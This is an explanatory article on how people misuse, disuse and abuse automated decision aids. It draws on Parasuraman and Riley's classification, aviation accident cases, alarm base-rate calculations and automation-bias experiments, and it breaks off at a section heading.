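# Misuse and abuse of automated decision aids

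## What decision aids do and how people fail with them

A decision aid is an automated system that alerts a person to a situation or recommends a judgment or an action. Examples include a cockpit alarm that warns of rising ground and a program that marks suspicious X-ray images for a doctor. People can rely on these aids too much or too little, and those who design and install the aids can make it nearly impossible for users to work well. The best-known terms for these failures in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, come from a 1997 paper in which Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation.

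### Automation, aids and reliance

Automation means a machine carrying out a function that a person performed or could perform. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, covers only functions that a human formerly carried out. A textbook chapter on human–computer interaction, also called *Automation*, adds functions that a human conceivably could carry out. The wider definition suits decision aids better. A hospital that never had the staff to read every X-ray twice can buy a program to do the second reading, but that program would not be automation under the narrower definition.

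Alarms are also automated decision aids. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, a NASA study of airline cockpits, Wiener and Curry (1980) noted that every alerting and warning system takes over a monitoring task. The computer monitors the pilot, whereas a pilot using an autopilot has to monitor the computer.

An operator is the person who works with the aid and can accept, check or ignore its output. Reliance means acting on that output, or on the aid's silence, without checking independently. A pilot who does not look at the altimeter because no altitude alarm has sounded relies on the alarm as much as a pilot who hears it and climbs.

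An alerting aid signals that something needs attention and leaves the response to the operator. A recommending aid proposes the response. Wiener and Curry gave the example of an airliner that has to divert, where the captain must weigh the weather, runway, fuel price, maintenance facilities and many other factors for each candidate airport. Equipment could only compute the alternatives, or it could also suggest a "best" one. They left open which would help the captain more.

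In practice the two kinds of aid overlap, because the order of a list of options can work as a recommendation. In December 1995 the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757, descending toward Cali in Colombia, typed part of a navigation beacon's code into the flight management computer and got a list of matches. They picked the first entry, which was a beacon at Bogotá, far behind the aircraft. The computer began the turn, and the aircraft hit a mountain. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) attributes the crew's choice to overlearned behaviour.

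An alert can also include a recommendation. The ground proximity warning system, which Congress made compulsory in 1974, sounds an alarm with a command to pull up. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) includes an account by a pilot who had triggered it with an intentionally steep descent into San Francisco. The alarm was so loud that the crew could not hear one another's callouts. It could also mean a high sink rate, a wrong flap or landing-gear setting, or ground dead ahead, and the pilot had to guess which. The pilot wrote that the reaction of pulling up at once "is simply not there".

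### An invented example

The hospital in this example is invented, and so are its staff and all the numbers. It buys an aid that screens chest X-rays and marks the ones that suggest disease. The aid is right nine times in ten. Out of 1,000 images, 100 show disease and 900 do not, and the aid sorts them like this:

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Unmarked | 10 | 810 | 820 |

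An aid's reliability is the share of cases it gets right, here 90 per cent. That single figure doesn't show how differently an operator should treat marked and unmarked images. Half of the marks are false, because healthy patients outnumber sick ones nine to one and even a small error rate among them produces many false marks. Only about one in eighty unmarked images shows disease.

Anna uses the aid well. She reads every marked image closely before she refers the patient for tests, and she gives most unmarked images only a quick look. But the hospital has found in its own checks that the aid often fails on patients who have had chest surgery, so she reads their images in full, marked or not.

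Peter accepts all the aid's advice, so he refers the 180 marked patients and sends the other 820 home. He makes the same 100 errors as the aid, referring 90 healthy people for tests they do not need and sending 10 sick people home.

Ruth has ignored the aid since her first week, when she followed up a series of false marks. She reads all 1,000 images unaided and gets 150 wrong.

A manager at the hospital's second clinic has installed the same aid and set a quota of one image every 20 seconds. A close reading takes two minutes. At the manager's pace, the whole batch takes about five and a half hours, but closely reading just the 180 marked images would take six. The readers there refer every marked patient and send everyone else home, so their recorded decisions are identical to Peter's.

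### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Parasuraman and Riley define *use* neutrally, as an operator voluntarily switching automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance on automation, and Peter may be an example. *Disuse* is neglect of automation, as in Ruth's case. *Abuse* occurs when designers automate functions, or managers introduce automation, without due regard for the effects on human performance. The manager's quota is an example. Parasuraman and Riley noted that abuse can promote misuse and disuse by operators, as it has at the second clinic.

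Whether Peter relies too much on the aid depends on the standard he is compared with. He makes 100 errors where Ruth makes 150, so if he reads no better than she does, accepting everything is better than working alone. He then overrelies only if he could have done better by checking as Anna does. Any claim of overreliance assumes a standard of this kind. The usual one is appropriate reliance, which means relying on the aid when that gives the better expected result, and not otherwise. Applying it requires some knowledge of how well the operator would have done without the aid, or with more checking, which is hard to get outside an invented example.

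In AI policy, "misuse" has a different meaning and usually refers to deliberate harm. When Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that people are misusing AI systems, they mean scams, fraud, blackmail and intimate images made without consent, and their worry about misuse in biology concerns weapons. People who misuse AI in this sense get what they want from it. Peter wants his patients to be well, so his case fits Lee and See's (2004) description, in *Trust in Automation*, of misuse as something people do "inadvertently". Legislators use "reasonably foreseeable misuse" to mean something closer to using a system for a purpose its maker didn't intend. That doesn't describe Peter either, because he acts on the aid's marks, as its maker intended.

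"Abuse" can also be misread. The manager at the second clinic harms the readers' work without doing anything to the aid itself. The term does not refer to hacking a system or feeding it false data.

### Errors and habits

Operators who rely on an aid make two kinds of error when it is wrong. They make an omission error when they fail to act on a problem because the aid did not report it, and a commission error when they follow its wrong advice. Peter makes 10 omission errors and 90 commission errors per 1,000 images.

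Both hazards have occurred in aviation. In May 1976, the radar data processing at Miami's air traffic control centre failed for five minutes. The indicator that should have shown that the display was frozen also failed, so the controllers' screens looked normal. Billings and colleagues cite the case as an example of trouble with automation. A controller who missed a conflict between two aircraft in those minutes would have made an omission error, and checking the screen more would probably not have helped.

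A commission error does not by itself prove misuse. Wiener and Curry describe a Texas International DC-9 taking off from Denver that had reached about 150 knots when the control column began to shake, the warning for a stall. Airspeed and pitch readings were normal, and both pilots had met false stall warnings on take-off before, but they abandoned the take-off. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, with severe damage and some injuries, and the warning turned out to be false. Yet Wiener and Curry thought the crew probably had little choice but to treat it as real, since the alternative was to take off in an aircraft that might not fly.

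Complacency and automation bias are ways of working, whereas omission and commission errors are single events. Complacency means checking an automated system less than some standard requires, so that the operator misses its failures or notices them late. Whether an operator is complacent therefore also depends on the standard. Anna gives most unmarked images only a quick look, which would count as complacency only if the hospital's rules required more.

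Mosier and Skitka coined the term "automation bias" in 1996 for using an aid's output as a shortcut instead of seeking and weighing information. Dzindolet and colleagues treat it as a matter of degree. In the extreme case, the operator accepts the aid's answer immediately. In milder cases, the operator still deliberates but gives the aid's answer too much weight.

### Cockpits and the trouble with "complacency"

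Many of these ideas came from research on airline cockpits. By 1980 cheap microprocessors had made it feasible to automate much of what pilots did by hand, and Wiener and Curry wrote that the question had become whether a function should be automated, rather than whether it could be. *Human Factors of Flight-deck Automation*, by Boehm-Davis, Curry and Wiener, reports on a workshop that NASA and the industry held on the same question.

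The aviation industry had strong reasons to automate. Investigators attributed more than half of aircraft accidents to "human error", which tempted designers to remove the human. Jet fuel rose from about 38 cents a gallon in 1978 to 70 cents by the end of 1979, and one analysis of a major US carrier found that a 3 per cent saving in fuel could raise profits by 23 per cent. Alarms had also multiplied, often because manufacturers added one after each serious accident. Wiener and Curry counted 188 warning and caution alerts on the Boeing 707 and 455 on the 747. They credited the ground proximity warning system with a dramatic fall in collisions with terrain, but noted that pilots often denounced it for its false alarms.

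In April 1976 NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots, controllers and anyone else in aviation could report hazards confidentially. It received 1,464 reports in its first three months. Billings and colleagues, who ran it, singled out automation as a source of human-factors problems whose potential for serious harm "may not be fully understood". The scheme also defined complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lapse of vigilance because the person assumes, without justification, that the system is in a satisfactory state.

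"Complacency" was a convenient word that covered very different things. In December 1972 an Eastern Airlines L-1011 was approaching Miami on a clear night when a landing-gear light failed to come on. The crew left the aircraft on autopilot at 2,000 feet while they worked on the light. The captain and first officer had removed the bulb fitting and were struggling to put it back when the autopilot disengaged. Nobody noticed. The aircraft descended slowly and crashed in the Everglades, even though the crew had working instruments, an altitude chime had sounded, and a radar operator had radioed an ambiguous question. Wiener and Curry classed the crash as a failure to monitor. One could call this complacency about the autopilot, but the crew were also busy with the light.

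Wiener and Curry also quoted a letter from a flight training manager about good first officers who had flown the highly automated L-1011. After as little as eight or nine months on it, they showed "inactivity or complacency" when they moved to the older Boeing 707 to train as captains, and the airline doubled their en-route training time. The letter is weak evidence about attitude, because trainers were also reporting at the time that pilots lost manual skill on automated aircraft, and a pilot who is out of practice may look much like one who has stopped paying attention. *Human factors of the high technology cockpit*, another NASA study, found that many pilots were themselves concerned that complacency would affect their performance on equipment that worked reliably and as advertised.

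High reliability may have been part of the problem. Wiener and Curry supposed that operators of very unreliable equipment expect malfunctions and become adept at handling them, while operators of very reliable equipment seldom have to handle any. Equipment in between could be "quite insidious" because it seems highly reliable, then fails when the operator may be unable to cope. They offered this as a plausible guess and had no data to support it.

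Complacency, meanwhile, had no agreed definition. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article by an aviation consultancy, lists definitions based on boredom, overconfidence, contentment, workload and trust, along with an older one that attributes complacency to experience, training and knowledge, which ought to prevent accidents. The term is still disputed. SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an aviation-safety reference work, reports the objection that the term replaces one big word with another and creates the illusion of having understood the risk.

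Wiener raised this doubt in the title of a 1981 conference paper, *Complacency: Is the Term Useful for Air Safety?* Later researchers took from it the description of complacency as a state with a "low index of suspicion", which is hardly more precise than other definitions. His call for experiments to replace the vague definitions was more useful. An experimenter can make an automated system fail at a known moment and record whether the operator notices, without having to guess at anyone's state of mind after a crash. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published a study that found overreliance among operators monitoring automation, and they kept the name complacency for it.

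## Parasuraman and Riley's classification

The 1993 monitoring study dealt with operators who check automation too little. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley's article *Humans and Automation*, published in *Human Factors*, placed this failure in a wider scheme alongside the opposite failure and the decisions by designers and managers that encourage both. Parasuraman was then at the Catholic University of America, and Riley worked at the Honeywell Technology Center in Minneapolis, part of a company that makes cockpit equipment. They observed that most writing on automation dealt with sensors, controls and software, whereas their article was about how people use it.

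The FAA's design standard took its narrow definition of automation partly from Parasuraman and Riley's article. Parasuraman and Riley also wrote that once a machine has taken over a function completely and permanently, people stop calling the function automation and see it as simply what the machine does. Few passengers think of lifts as automated, though attendants once operated them.

Parasuraman and Riley wrote in 1997 that automation of decision making, planning and creative thinking "remains rare", as quoted in *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army report on air defence (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005). That was a fair judgement then, but it no longer is. The four categories don't depend on it because they concern how people treat a machine's output, whatever produced it.

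### Use

Parasuraman and Riley define use as voluntarily switching automation on or off, a definition that suits an autopilot better than a decision aid. In the invented hospital, Anna cannot turn the aid on or off. It marks every image, and she chooses how far to rely on each mark.

A ten-step scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, which Hawley and colleagues reproduce, helps to show where the difference lies. The computer gives no help at step 1, offers a full set of possible actions at step 2, narrows them to a few at step 3, and suggests one at step 4. It carries out its suggestion at step 5 if the operator approves, and at step 6 unless the operator vetoes it within a limited time. From step 7 it acts first and may or may not report afterwards, and at step 10 it ignores the operator altogether. Aids that recommend belong mostly at steps 2 to 4, where nothing happens unless the operator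 acts. If a distracted operator does nothing, the computer holds off at step 5 but proceeds at step 6.

Parasuraman and Riley wrote that trust, mental workload and risk influence whether operators use automation. They also discussed operators' confidence in their own ability and the mental effort of deciding whether to use the automation.

According to the FAA's *Automation*, which draws on experiments from the 1980s and 1990s, an operator's trust in an aid is fairly stable most of the time, grows slowly with reliable performance and can drop suddenly after a serious failure. Trust drops further when the failure has worse consequences, and it is harder to regain than to gain in the first place. Two operators may therefore trust the same aid differently, even if its overall reliability has been the same for both, because one of them saw it fail badly last month.

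Self-confidence matters because the operator is choosing between using the aid and doing the job manually. Someone who only partly trusts an aid may still use it if they trust themselves less, while an expert with the same opinion of the aid may leave it off.

A heavy workload can make people more or less likely to use automation, because handing a task over to the machine also takes work. Suppose, for illustration, that reprogramming a flight computer for a new runway takes two minutes and saves the pilot five minutes of effort over the rest of the approach. A pilot with ten quiet minutes ahead gains by reprogramming it, but a busier pilot who must turn within 60 seconds doesn't have time and flies by hand, despite needing the help more. The FAA's *Automation* reports that experts with badly designed systems similarly cope by using only some of the available functions, especially when they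 are busiest. It cites Parasuraman and Riley, among others, for the rule that automation should not increase the demand for conscious thought.

High stakes may also lead a nervous operator to defer to the aid and a confident one to take over.

These influences interact, and people differ widely in how they respond to them. Parasuraman and Riley concluded that predicting automation use is difficult, which limits what a designer can promise. A study might show that most operators will rely on an aid under given conditions but be of little help in predicting whether a particular operator will.

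### Misuse

Parasuraman and Riley gave misuse two results: failures of monitoring and decision biases.

In a failure of monitoring, the automation goes wrong and the operator doesn't notice in time. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. This could happen without anyone on the bridge accepting a bad recommendation, because the crew only had to keep assuming that the displayed position was right.

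In a decision bias, the operator does make a judgment, but the aid distorts it. The operator may see contrary evidence and give it too little weight, or may not look for any because the aid has already supplied an answer. Mosier and Skitka's automation bias belongs in this category. A monitoring failure and a decision bias can produce the same error. If Peter sends home a patient with visible disease because the aid left the image unmarked, he may never have looked at the image, or he may have seen a shadow and dismissed it because the aid had not marked it. The hospital's records would show the same decision in either case.

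Parasuraman and Riley listed three things that affect monitoring: the operator's workload, the reliability and consistency of the automation, and how noticeable the indicators of its state are.

Workload is relevant because monitoring a machine takes effort. The FAA's *Automation* argues that monitoring tasks use up a lot of mental capacity and are often frustrating, and it rejects the idea that attention fades because they provide too little stimulation. It recommends that nobody do pure monitoring for more than 20 minutes at a time, since laboratory studies had found that people who also had other tasks got worse at monitoring automation within that period.

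Reliability complicates any account of misuse, because the better the automation, the more sensible it is to rely on it. Yet the FAA's standard also warns that constantly high reliability may make people monitor less vigilantly, as Wiener and Curry guessed in 1980. An operator who checks a very good system less often than a poor one may be dividing their time well, and this becomes misuse only when they reduce their checks too far.

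How easily an operator can notice the machine's state depends on the designer. The controllers at Miami in 1976 had no indicator that their normal-looking screens had frozen. The FAA's standard describes automation with poor feedback as "silent" and requires designers to make failures unambiguously obvious. An indicator that a busy person will probably overlook is a harder case, because the operator could have seen it and the designer could have made it easier to see. Parasuraman and Riley discussed the effect of such indicators under misuse, which shows that they did not attribute misuse to the operator's character alone.

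### Disuse

Operators who underuse automation may switch it off, bypass it, or leave it running but ignore it. Lee and See mention paper mills where some operators put the expected benefits of automated controllers at risk by rejecting them. Ruth's refusal to use the X-ray aid is the same failure on a smaller scale.

Parasuraman and Riley thought that false alarms commonly cause disuse, meaning the neglect or underuse of automation. They attributed these false alarms to the way people set alarms, often trading false alarms against missed hazards without considering the base rate, or how common the hazard is.

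An illustration shows how much the base rate matters. The numbers are invented. Suppose a hazard is present in 1 case in 1,000. An alarm catches 99 per cent of hazards and sounds in 5 per cent of safe cases. Over 100,000 cases, it produces these results:

| | Hazard | No hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 4,995 | 5,094 |
| No alarm | 1 | 94,905 | 94,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

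Only 99 of the 5,094 alarms are true, or about 2 per cent. The general formula is Bayes' theorem. If *p* is the base rate, *h* the share of hazards that the alarm catches and *f* the share of safe cases in which it sounds, then the probability that an alarm is true is

*ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With these figures that is 0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.04995), or 0.019.

Detecting more hazards would barely increase the share of alarms that are true. Even if the system caught every hazard, only 2 per cent of its alarms would be true, because nearly all of them come from the huge number of safe cases. Reducing false alarms would help far more. If the alarm sounded in 0.5 per cent of safe cases instead of 5 per cent, about one alarm in six would be true. For half of the alarms to be true, the alarm could sound in only about one safe case in 1,000.

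The alarm is still a useful instrument, and it is correct in 95 per cent of cases. When it sounds, a hazard is about 19 times more likely than it was before. When it stays silent, the chance of a hazard is about 1 in 95,000, so an operator who relies on its silence is nearly always right. But day to day, the operator mostly experiences the alarm as interruptions, and 98 in 100 of them are false alarms.

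Whether ignoring such an alarm is a mistake depends on the stakes. The operator must check about 51 alarms to find one hazard. If a check takes a minute and the hazard is a collision, it is worth spending 51 minutes on checks to prevent it, and ignoring the alarm is disuse. If the hazard is a jam in an office printer, the operator may do better to wait for the jam. A low response rate therefore doesn't prove underuse, which must be judged against a standard, as overreliance must.

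The designer also has to consider what operators will do after months of mostly false alarms. If they come to check only half the alarms, chosen more or less at random, they will act on about 50 hazards in 100, even though the alarm still detects 99. A less sensitive setting that catches 90 hazards in 100 and sounds in 0.5 per cent of safe cases would give about 590 alarms instead of 5,094, and about 15 per cent of the 590 would be true. If operators check every one, they will act on 90 hazards in 100, more than with the original setting, even though the equipment detects fewer.

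A designer who picks the first setting based only on the equipment test fails to consider human performance. This is abuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, and it results in the operators' disuse. False alarms can also occur without abuse. The FAA's *Automation* points out that when a hazard is rare, even a very sensitive warning system will inevitably give false alarms, and it asks designers to tell users this. The designer in the illustration failed to consider a better option, but another designer might find that any quieter setting would miss too many hazards. If an operator ignored that designer's alarm, it would be disuse that abuse had not caused.

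### Abuse

Abuse occurs when designers automate a function, or managers introduce the automation into a workplace, while neglecting the people who will work with it. Parasuraman and Riley wrote that the operator's role then tends to become a by-product of the automation.

Hawley and colleagues explain how a person's job can become a by-product of automation. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts proposed giving people the tasks that people do better and machines the tasks that machines do better, which was workable while machines could do little. A later approach, which Hawley and colleagues credit to Alphonse Chapanis, was to give the machine everything it could do. People got whatever was too hard or too expensive to automate, and nobody had designed the leftover tasks as a job. There might be too much work, or so little that staying alert became the main difficulty. The tasks might also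 not fit together. Hawley and colleagues consider this last fault the subtlest, because operators with fragmentary tasks have trouble understanding how the whole process behaves, and without that understanding they are unlikely to be much use when they suddenly have to take over.

They report Parasuraman and Riley as arguing that automation changes the nature of an operator's work more than it replaces the operator's tasks, often in ways that designers and managers do not anticipate. In air defence, operators who once engaged targets themselves became supervisors of a computer that does so. Hawley and colleagues admitted that nobody understood well what this different job consists of or how to train people for it. Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, find that designers in general are similarly surprised. Designers use automation to reduce human involvement and are disappointed,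 because the human role becomes more important as automation becomes more powerful.

Managers can commit abuse before design begins. Hawley and colleagues cite an account of real projects in which management decides in advance that the machine will perform certain functions, sometimes with no systematic analysis, and the designer has to work around the decision. Managers can also commit abuse after the equipment is installed, through the rules they set for its use, such as the quota in the invented example of the second clinic. In a real case, the fatal Washington Metro collision of 1996, managers had required train operators to leave the braking to the computer.

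Designers often automate a function because operators get it wrong. Parasuraman and Riley also argued that making a system safer against operators' errors exposes it more to designers' errors. Their example is the weight-on-wheels interlock on airliners. Ground spoilers are wing panels that destroy lift after landing, and thrust reversers turn the engines' thrust forward to slow the aircraft. Deploying them by mistake in flight could be disastrous. Designers therefore added sensors that detect whether the wheels are carrying the aircraft's weight, and logic that blocks the devices until they are.

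The interlock that keeps pilots from deploying spoilers and thrust reversers in flight also blocks them on the ground if its logic wrongly treats the aircraft as still airborne. In September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway at Warsaw, with one main landing gear touching down well before the other. The spoilers and reversers did not deploy for about nine seconds because the flight rule still applied. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died.

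MITRE (2021), a US research organisation, describes a warning with a comparable flaw. The DC-9 airliner's warning system for wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, is suppressed for seven seconds while the flaps are moving. On 2 July 1994, an aircraft met severe wind shear at 275 feet near Charlotte, North Carolina, while its flaps were moving, and crashed. Any pilot who took the absence of an alarm in those seconds as a sign of safety would have been relying on a system that could not warn them because of its design. More generally, MITRE notes that designers build alerts only for the failures they have identified, and they cannot foresee every failure.

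These accidents show that the error is still there, and that it has moved to a place where the operator can't correct it. USENIX's *ACME*, a conference presentation on computer systems, adds that design errors are harder to detect, tolerate and fix than operator errors. That seems right for rare conditions, because a pilot may notice their own mistake within seconds, while a designer's mistake may go unnoticed in every aircraft of the type for years, until a landing meets the conditions that expose it. The accidents don't show that the interlock or the suppression was a bad choice overall, because a fair test would also count the accidents that the interlock has prevented, and those leave nothing to investigate.

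### What separates misuse from abuse

The three failures differ in who acts, when they act and what they neglect:

| | Who acts | When | What they neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Operator | During the work, case by case | Checking the aid's output or its silence |
| Disuse | Operator | During the work, case by case | Help that the aid could give |
| Abuse | Designer or manager | Usually beforehand, for many cases at once | Effects on the operator's performance |

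An operator who relies too much on an aid in the morning can check more carefully in the afternoon, but a designer's bad alarm setting affects every operator on every shift, and correcting it may take a new version of the product. Designers do have more time to make their decisions. The operator at Warsaw had seconds, while the people who wrote the logic had time to consider unusual landings and could ask pilots about them.

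Neither definition requires ill will. A manager who sincerely believes that a new aid will relieve the staff still commits abuse by introducing it without due regard for how they will perform with it. Deciding how much regard is due requires a standard, much as identifying overreliance does. Most people would say that a manager who triples the pace of work should consider whether anyone will still have time to check the aid, though few would expect a manager to foresee everything operators might do.

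Parasuraman and Riley claimed that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, and it can do so in several ways. It promotes misuse when a quota leaves no time for checking, as at the second clinic. Operators whose job is mostly watching a screen also find it hard to stay attentive, and those who seldom do a task by hand lose the skill and confidence to overrule the machine. Abuse promotes disuse when constant false alarms lead operators to ignore warnings, or when a system takes ten steps to set up and operators leave it off. The same decision can produce both failures. If a manager installs a warning system prone to false alarms and cuts the staff, operators may ignore its warnings and also stop looking for trouble while it is silent.

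The claim that abuse "can promote" misuse is modest, because it would be true whether abuse caused most misuse or only a little of it. Accidents such as the one on the Washington Metro show that management decisions can constrain what operators do, but not how often operators would have relied too much on automation anyway. Some surely would, as Peter does at the first clinic, where he accepts every mark even though nobody has set a quota. Operators may also resist abuse. A reader at the second clinic could refuse to keep to 20 seconds and take the consequences.

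The same event can therefore fall into more than one category. Misuse and disuse describe what an operator does, and abuse describes one possible reason for it. An investigator who finds that the readers at the second clinic accepted false marks may call this misuse, but she still has to look for the reason. If she then learns about the quota, both misuse and abuse may apply. She also has to ask whether the readers had any real opportunity to rely less on the aid. If they had none, it is hard to call their behaviour overreliance.

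### Remedies

Parasuraman and Riley wanted their analysis to improve system design, operator training, and policies and procedures. Their recommendations follow the four categories, though several apply to more than one.

Parasuraman and Riley recommended teaching operators how the automation works and what its designers intended, so that operators can decide sensibly when to use it. Because individual choices are hard to predict, they wanted organisations to set out in procedures what an operator should consider, rather than leave the choice entirely to personal habit. The FAA's *Automation* credits them and the NASA researcher Charles Billings with a version of this advice in which procedures guide the user, who still makes the final decision. Parasuraman and Riley also wanted automation to be quick and easy to switch on and off, since a system that takes effort to manage uses up the time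 it should save.

To reduce misuse, Parasuraman and Riley recommended training people to recognise their own tendency to rely too much on automation. They noted that overreliance may be a sign that an operator lacks confidence in working by hand, in which case more practice at the task may help more than a warning about the machine. They also recommended feedback on what the automation is doing, noticeable enough to attract the attention of someone who has stopped looking. Norman (1989) had already argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* that the main problem is inadequate feedback, not the automation itself. In his view, automation works properly in normal conditions but gives the people in charge too little information, so they get into difficulty when a situation exceeds what the equipment can handle.

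A remedy for misuse has to fit how the operator came to miss the problem. Feedback, but not training, could have helped the controllers at Miami. Training could help Peter where feedback could not, because the X-ray is already in front of him and he needs a reason to look more than he needs another indicator.

To reduce disuse, Parasuraman and Riley advised designers to account for the base rate when they set an alarm's threshold, and to consider how false alarms affect later reliance when they set performance requirements. They also suggested alarms that indicate how likely a danger is. In the illustration above, such an alarm might give a quiet signal for weak evidence and a loud one for strong evidence. The operator would then have reason to treat the few loud alarms as urgent and look into the rest when time allows. However, the operator would have more to interpret, and under pressure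 may start to ignore every quiet signal, including the true ones.

Parasuraman and Riley address their remedies for abuse to people who may never operate the system. Designers should define the operator's role by the operator's responsibilities and capabilities, rather than assigning the operator whatever tasks the machine can't do. They should keep the operator actively involved, even if this somewhat reduces performance when everything is working. Parasuraman repeated this advice in 2000 with Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, and Hawley and colleagues passed it on to the Army. Designers should also consider the likelihood and consequences of their own errors before they take a function away from operators. They should explain their philosophy of automation to the managers who buy the system, so that managers don't impose working practices that the design can't support.

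Keeping the operator involved is the most contestable of these. An organisation that does so accepts slightly worse results on ordinary days in exchange for better results on a rare bad one. This is worthwhile if failures are serious and operators can actually correct them, but not if the operator's involvement mainly introduces new errors. At the invented hospital, having Ruth read everything herself keeps her involved, but she makes more errors than the aid does. Each case needs its own evidence on how active the operator should be, and the answer may change as aids improve.

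In 2008 John Lee, who had written *Trust in Automation* with Katrina See, reviewed the 1997 article and its influence. He found that it described how designers, managers and operators come to expect different things of the same automation. The second clinic shows how this might happen. The aid's maker expects doctors to read every image and treat the marks as a second opinion. The manager expects the aid to do the reading, because otherwise the purchase would save no time. The readers, who have 20 seconds per image, expect that somebody has checked whether the aid is good enough to work at that pace. Each expectation would be reasonable if one of the other parties were doing the checking, but none of them is.

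Lee also found vicious cycles in the article, in which the response to one failure produces the next. When an operator makes an error, designers and managers may lose faith in operators and give the machine more authority. The operators then have less practice and less information, so they do worse the next time they have to step in, which seems to strengthen the case for taking them out of the loop. Alarms can lead to a similar cycle. A crew ignores a warning that has usually been false, and has an accident. The manufacturer responds by adding another alarm, as Wiener and Curry saw happening in the 1970s, and crews are then even more tempted to ignore alarms.

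## The view that misuse is a biased decision process

Parasuraman and Riley treated failures of monitoring and biased decisions as separate results of misuse. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka proposed a common cause. In their view, people who have an aid use its output instead of looking for information themselves. They can therefore miss a problem when the aid gives no alert, or follow its advice when it is wrong.

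### Automation bias as a shortcut

Mosier and Skitka (1996), whom Dzindolet and colleagues quote, say automation bias occurs when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A cue is any information that bears on a judgment, such as a gauge reading or an alarm. A heuristic is a shortcut that takes less work than a full analysis.

Psychologists had studied heuristics since the early 1970s, when Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman wrote that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works, because people encounter common things more often. It leads to predictable errors when something else, such as newspaper coverage, makes a rare event easy to recall.

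An aid's output can work in a similar way. A pilot who wants to know whether an engine is on fire can compare several instruments or just read the message on the warning display. The message is usually right, so reading it alone usually gives the right answer with less work. When the message is wrong, a pilot who relies on it makes the same error as the aid, which makes the pilot's error predictable. The comparison is limited because an airline buys the aid so that pilots will use it, and its message may be the best single piece of evidence in the cockpit. Under Mosier and Skitka's definition, a pilot can give weight to the message without misusing the aid, as long as the message doesn't replace the search for other evidence.

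The meaning of "automation bias" has shifted slightly. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) used the term for the omission and commission errors that result from the shortcut. By that definition, Peter at the invented hospital shows automation bias only in the 100 cases where the aid is wrong. By the 1996 definition, he shows it whenever he accepts the aid's answer without looking at the image himself. The 1996 definition suits a claim about how people decide, because Peter does the same thing whether or not the aid is right.

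### Three explanations

Mosier and Skitka suggested three reasons why an aid's output might replace people's own search. Dzindolet and colleagues classify them as cognitive, social and motivational.

The cognitive reason is that people avoid mental effort when they can. Checking a gauge means looking away from something else, reading the gauge and comparing it with the aid's message. If people rely on aids to save this effort, they should check less when the information is harder to get, and make far fewer errors when someone shows them evidence that contradicts the aid.

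The social reason is that people treat the computer as an authority. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) links this to a belief that computers are smarter than their users. If so, people who think most highly of computers would follow wrong advice most often, even after seeing evidence against it. It is less clear whether they would also make more omission errors. When an aid gives no alert, there is no instruction to obey, although an operator could take the silence as an expert's assurance.

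The motivational reason is that people feel less responsible when they share work. For example, they cheer and clap less loudly in a group than alone. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, cites an experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone. If operators treat the aid as a teammate, they should miss more when they regard monitoring as the aid's job and check more when they feel personally accountable.

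### Students with and without an aid

People also miss events when they have no aid, so counting the events that aided operators miss is not enough to measure the aid's effect. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) therefore compared people doing the same simulated flight task with and without an aid.

In the experiment described in Skitka's NASA report, eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a moving target lined up with a symbol for their aircraft, which took constant attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. They had ten seconds to respond to a gauge. Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

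Each student faced 100 events over eight trials, each lasting a little over eight minutes. The aid handled 88 events correctly, gave no message for six, and gave a wrong instruction for six, such as telling the student to press the wrong button. The experimenters had told the students who had the aid that it could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and the map were always right.

The table gives the average number of correct responses. Its rows group the events by what the aid did for the half of the students who had one. The same grouping applies to the students without an aid because they faced the same events.

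| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right (88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent (6) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong (6) | 2.1 | about 6, by subtraction |
| All (100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

When the aid was silent, the students who had it missed 41 per cent of the events, while those without it missed 3 per cent. When the aid was wrong, the students who had it followed it 65 per cent of the time. Only one of them never followed it when it was wrong, and nearly a quarter followed it all six times.

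The gap between 41 and 3 per cent is the best single piece of evidence for Mosier and Skitka's view. General inattention can't explain it, because both groups had the same task and the same events. For the six silent events, the experimenters counted any button press as noticing, even the wrong one. This generous scoring may be why the unaided students did so much better on these events than on the ordinary ones, but the same rule applied to both groups.

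The aid did more good than harm overall in the experiment best known for showing its dangers. According to figures in the NASA report, students with the aid scored five points higher than those without it across all 100 events. The abstract of the 1999 paper reports that participants without the aid outperformed those with it, but this is true only of the events on which the aid failed.

The students followed the aid even though they underrated it. It announced 94 per cent of events and gave the right instruction 94 per cent of the time, but when asked afterwards, the students put these figures at about 81 and 82 per cent on average. The gauges on the same screen were infallible, and all the students remembered that they were accurate.

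### Professional pilots

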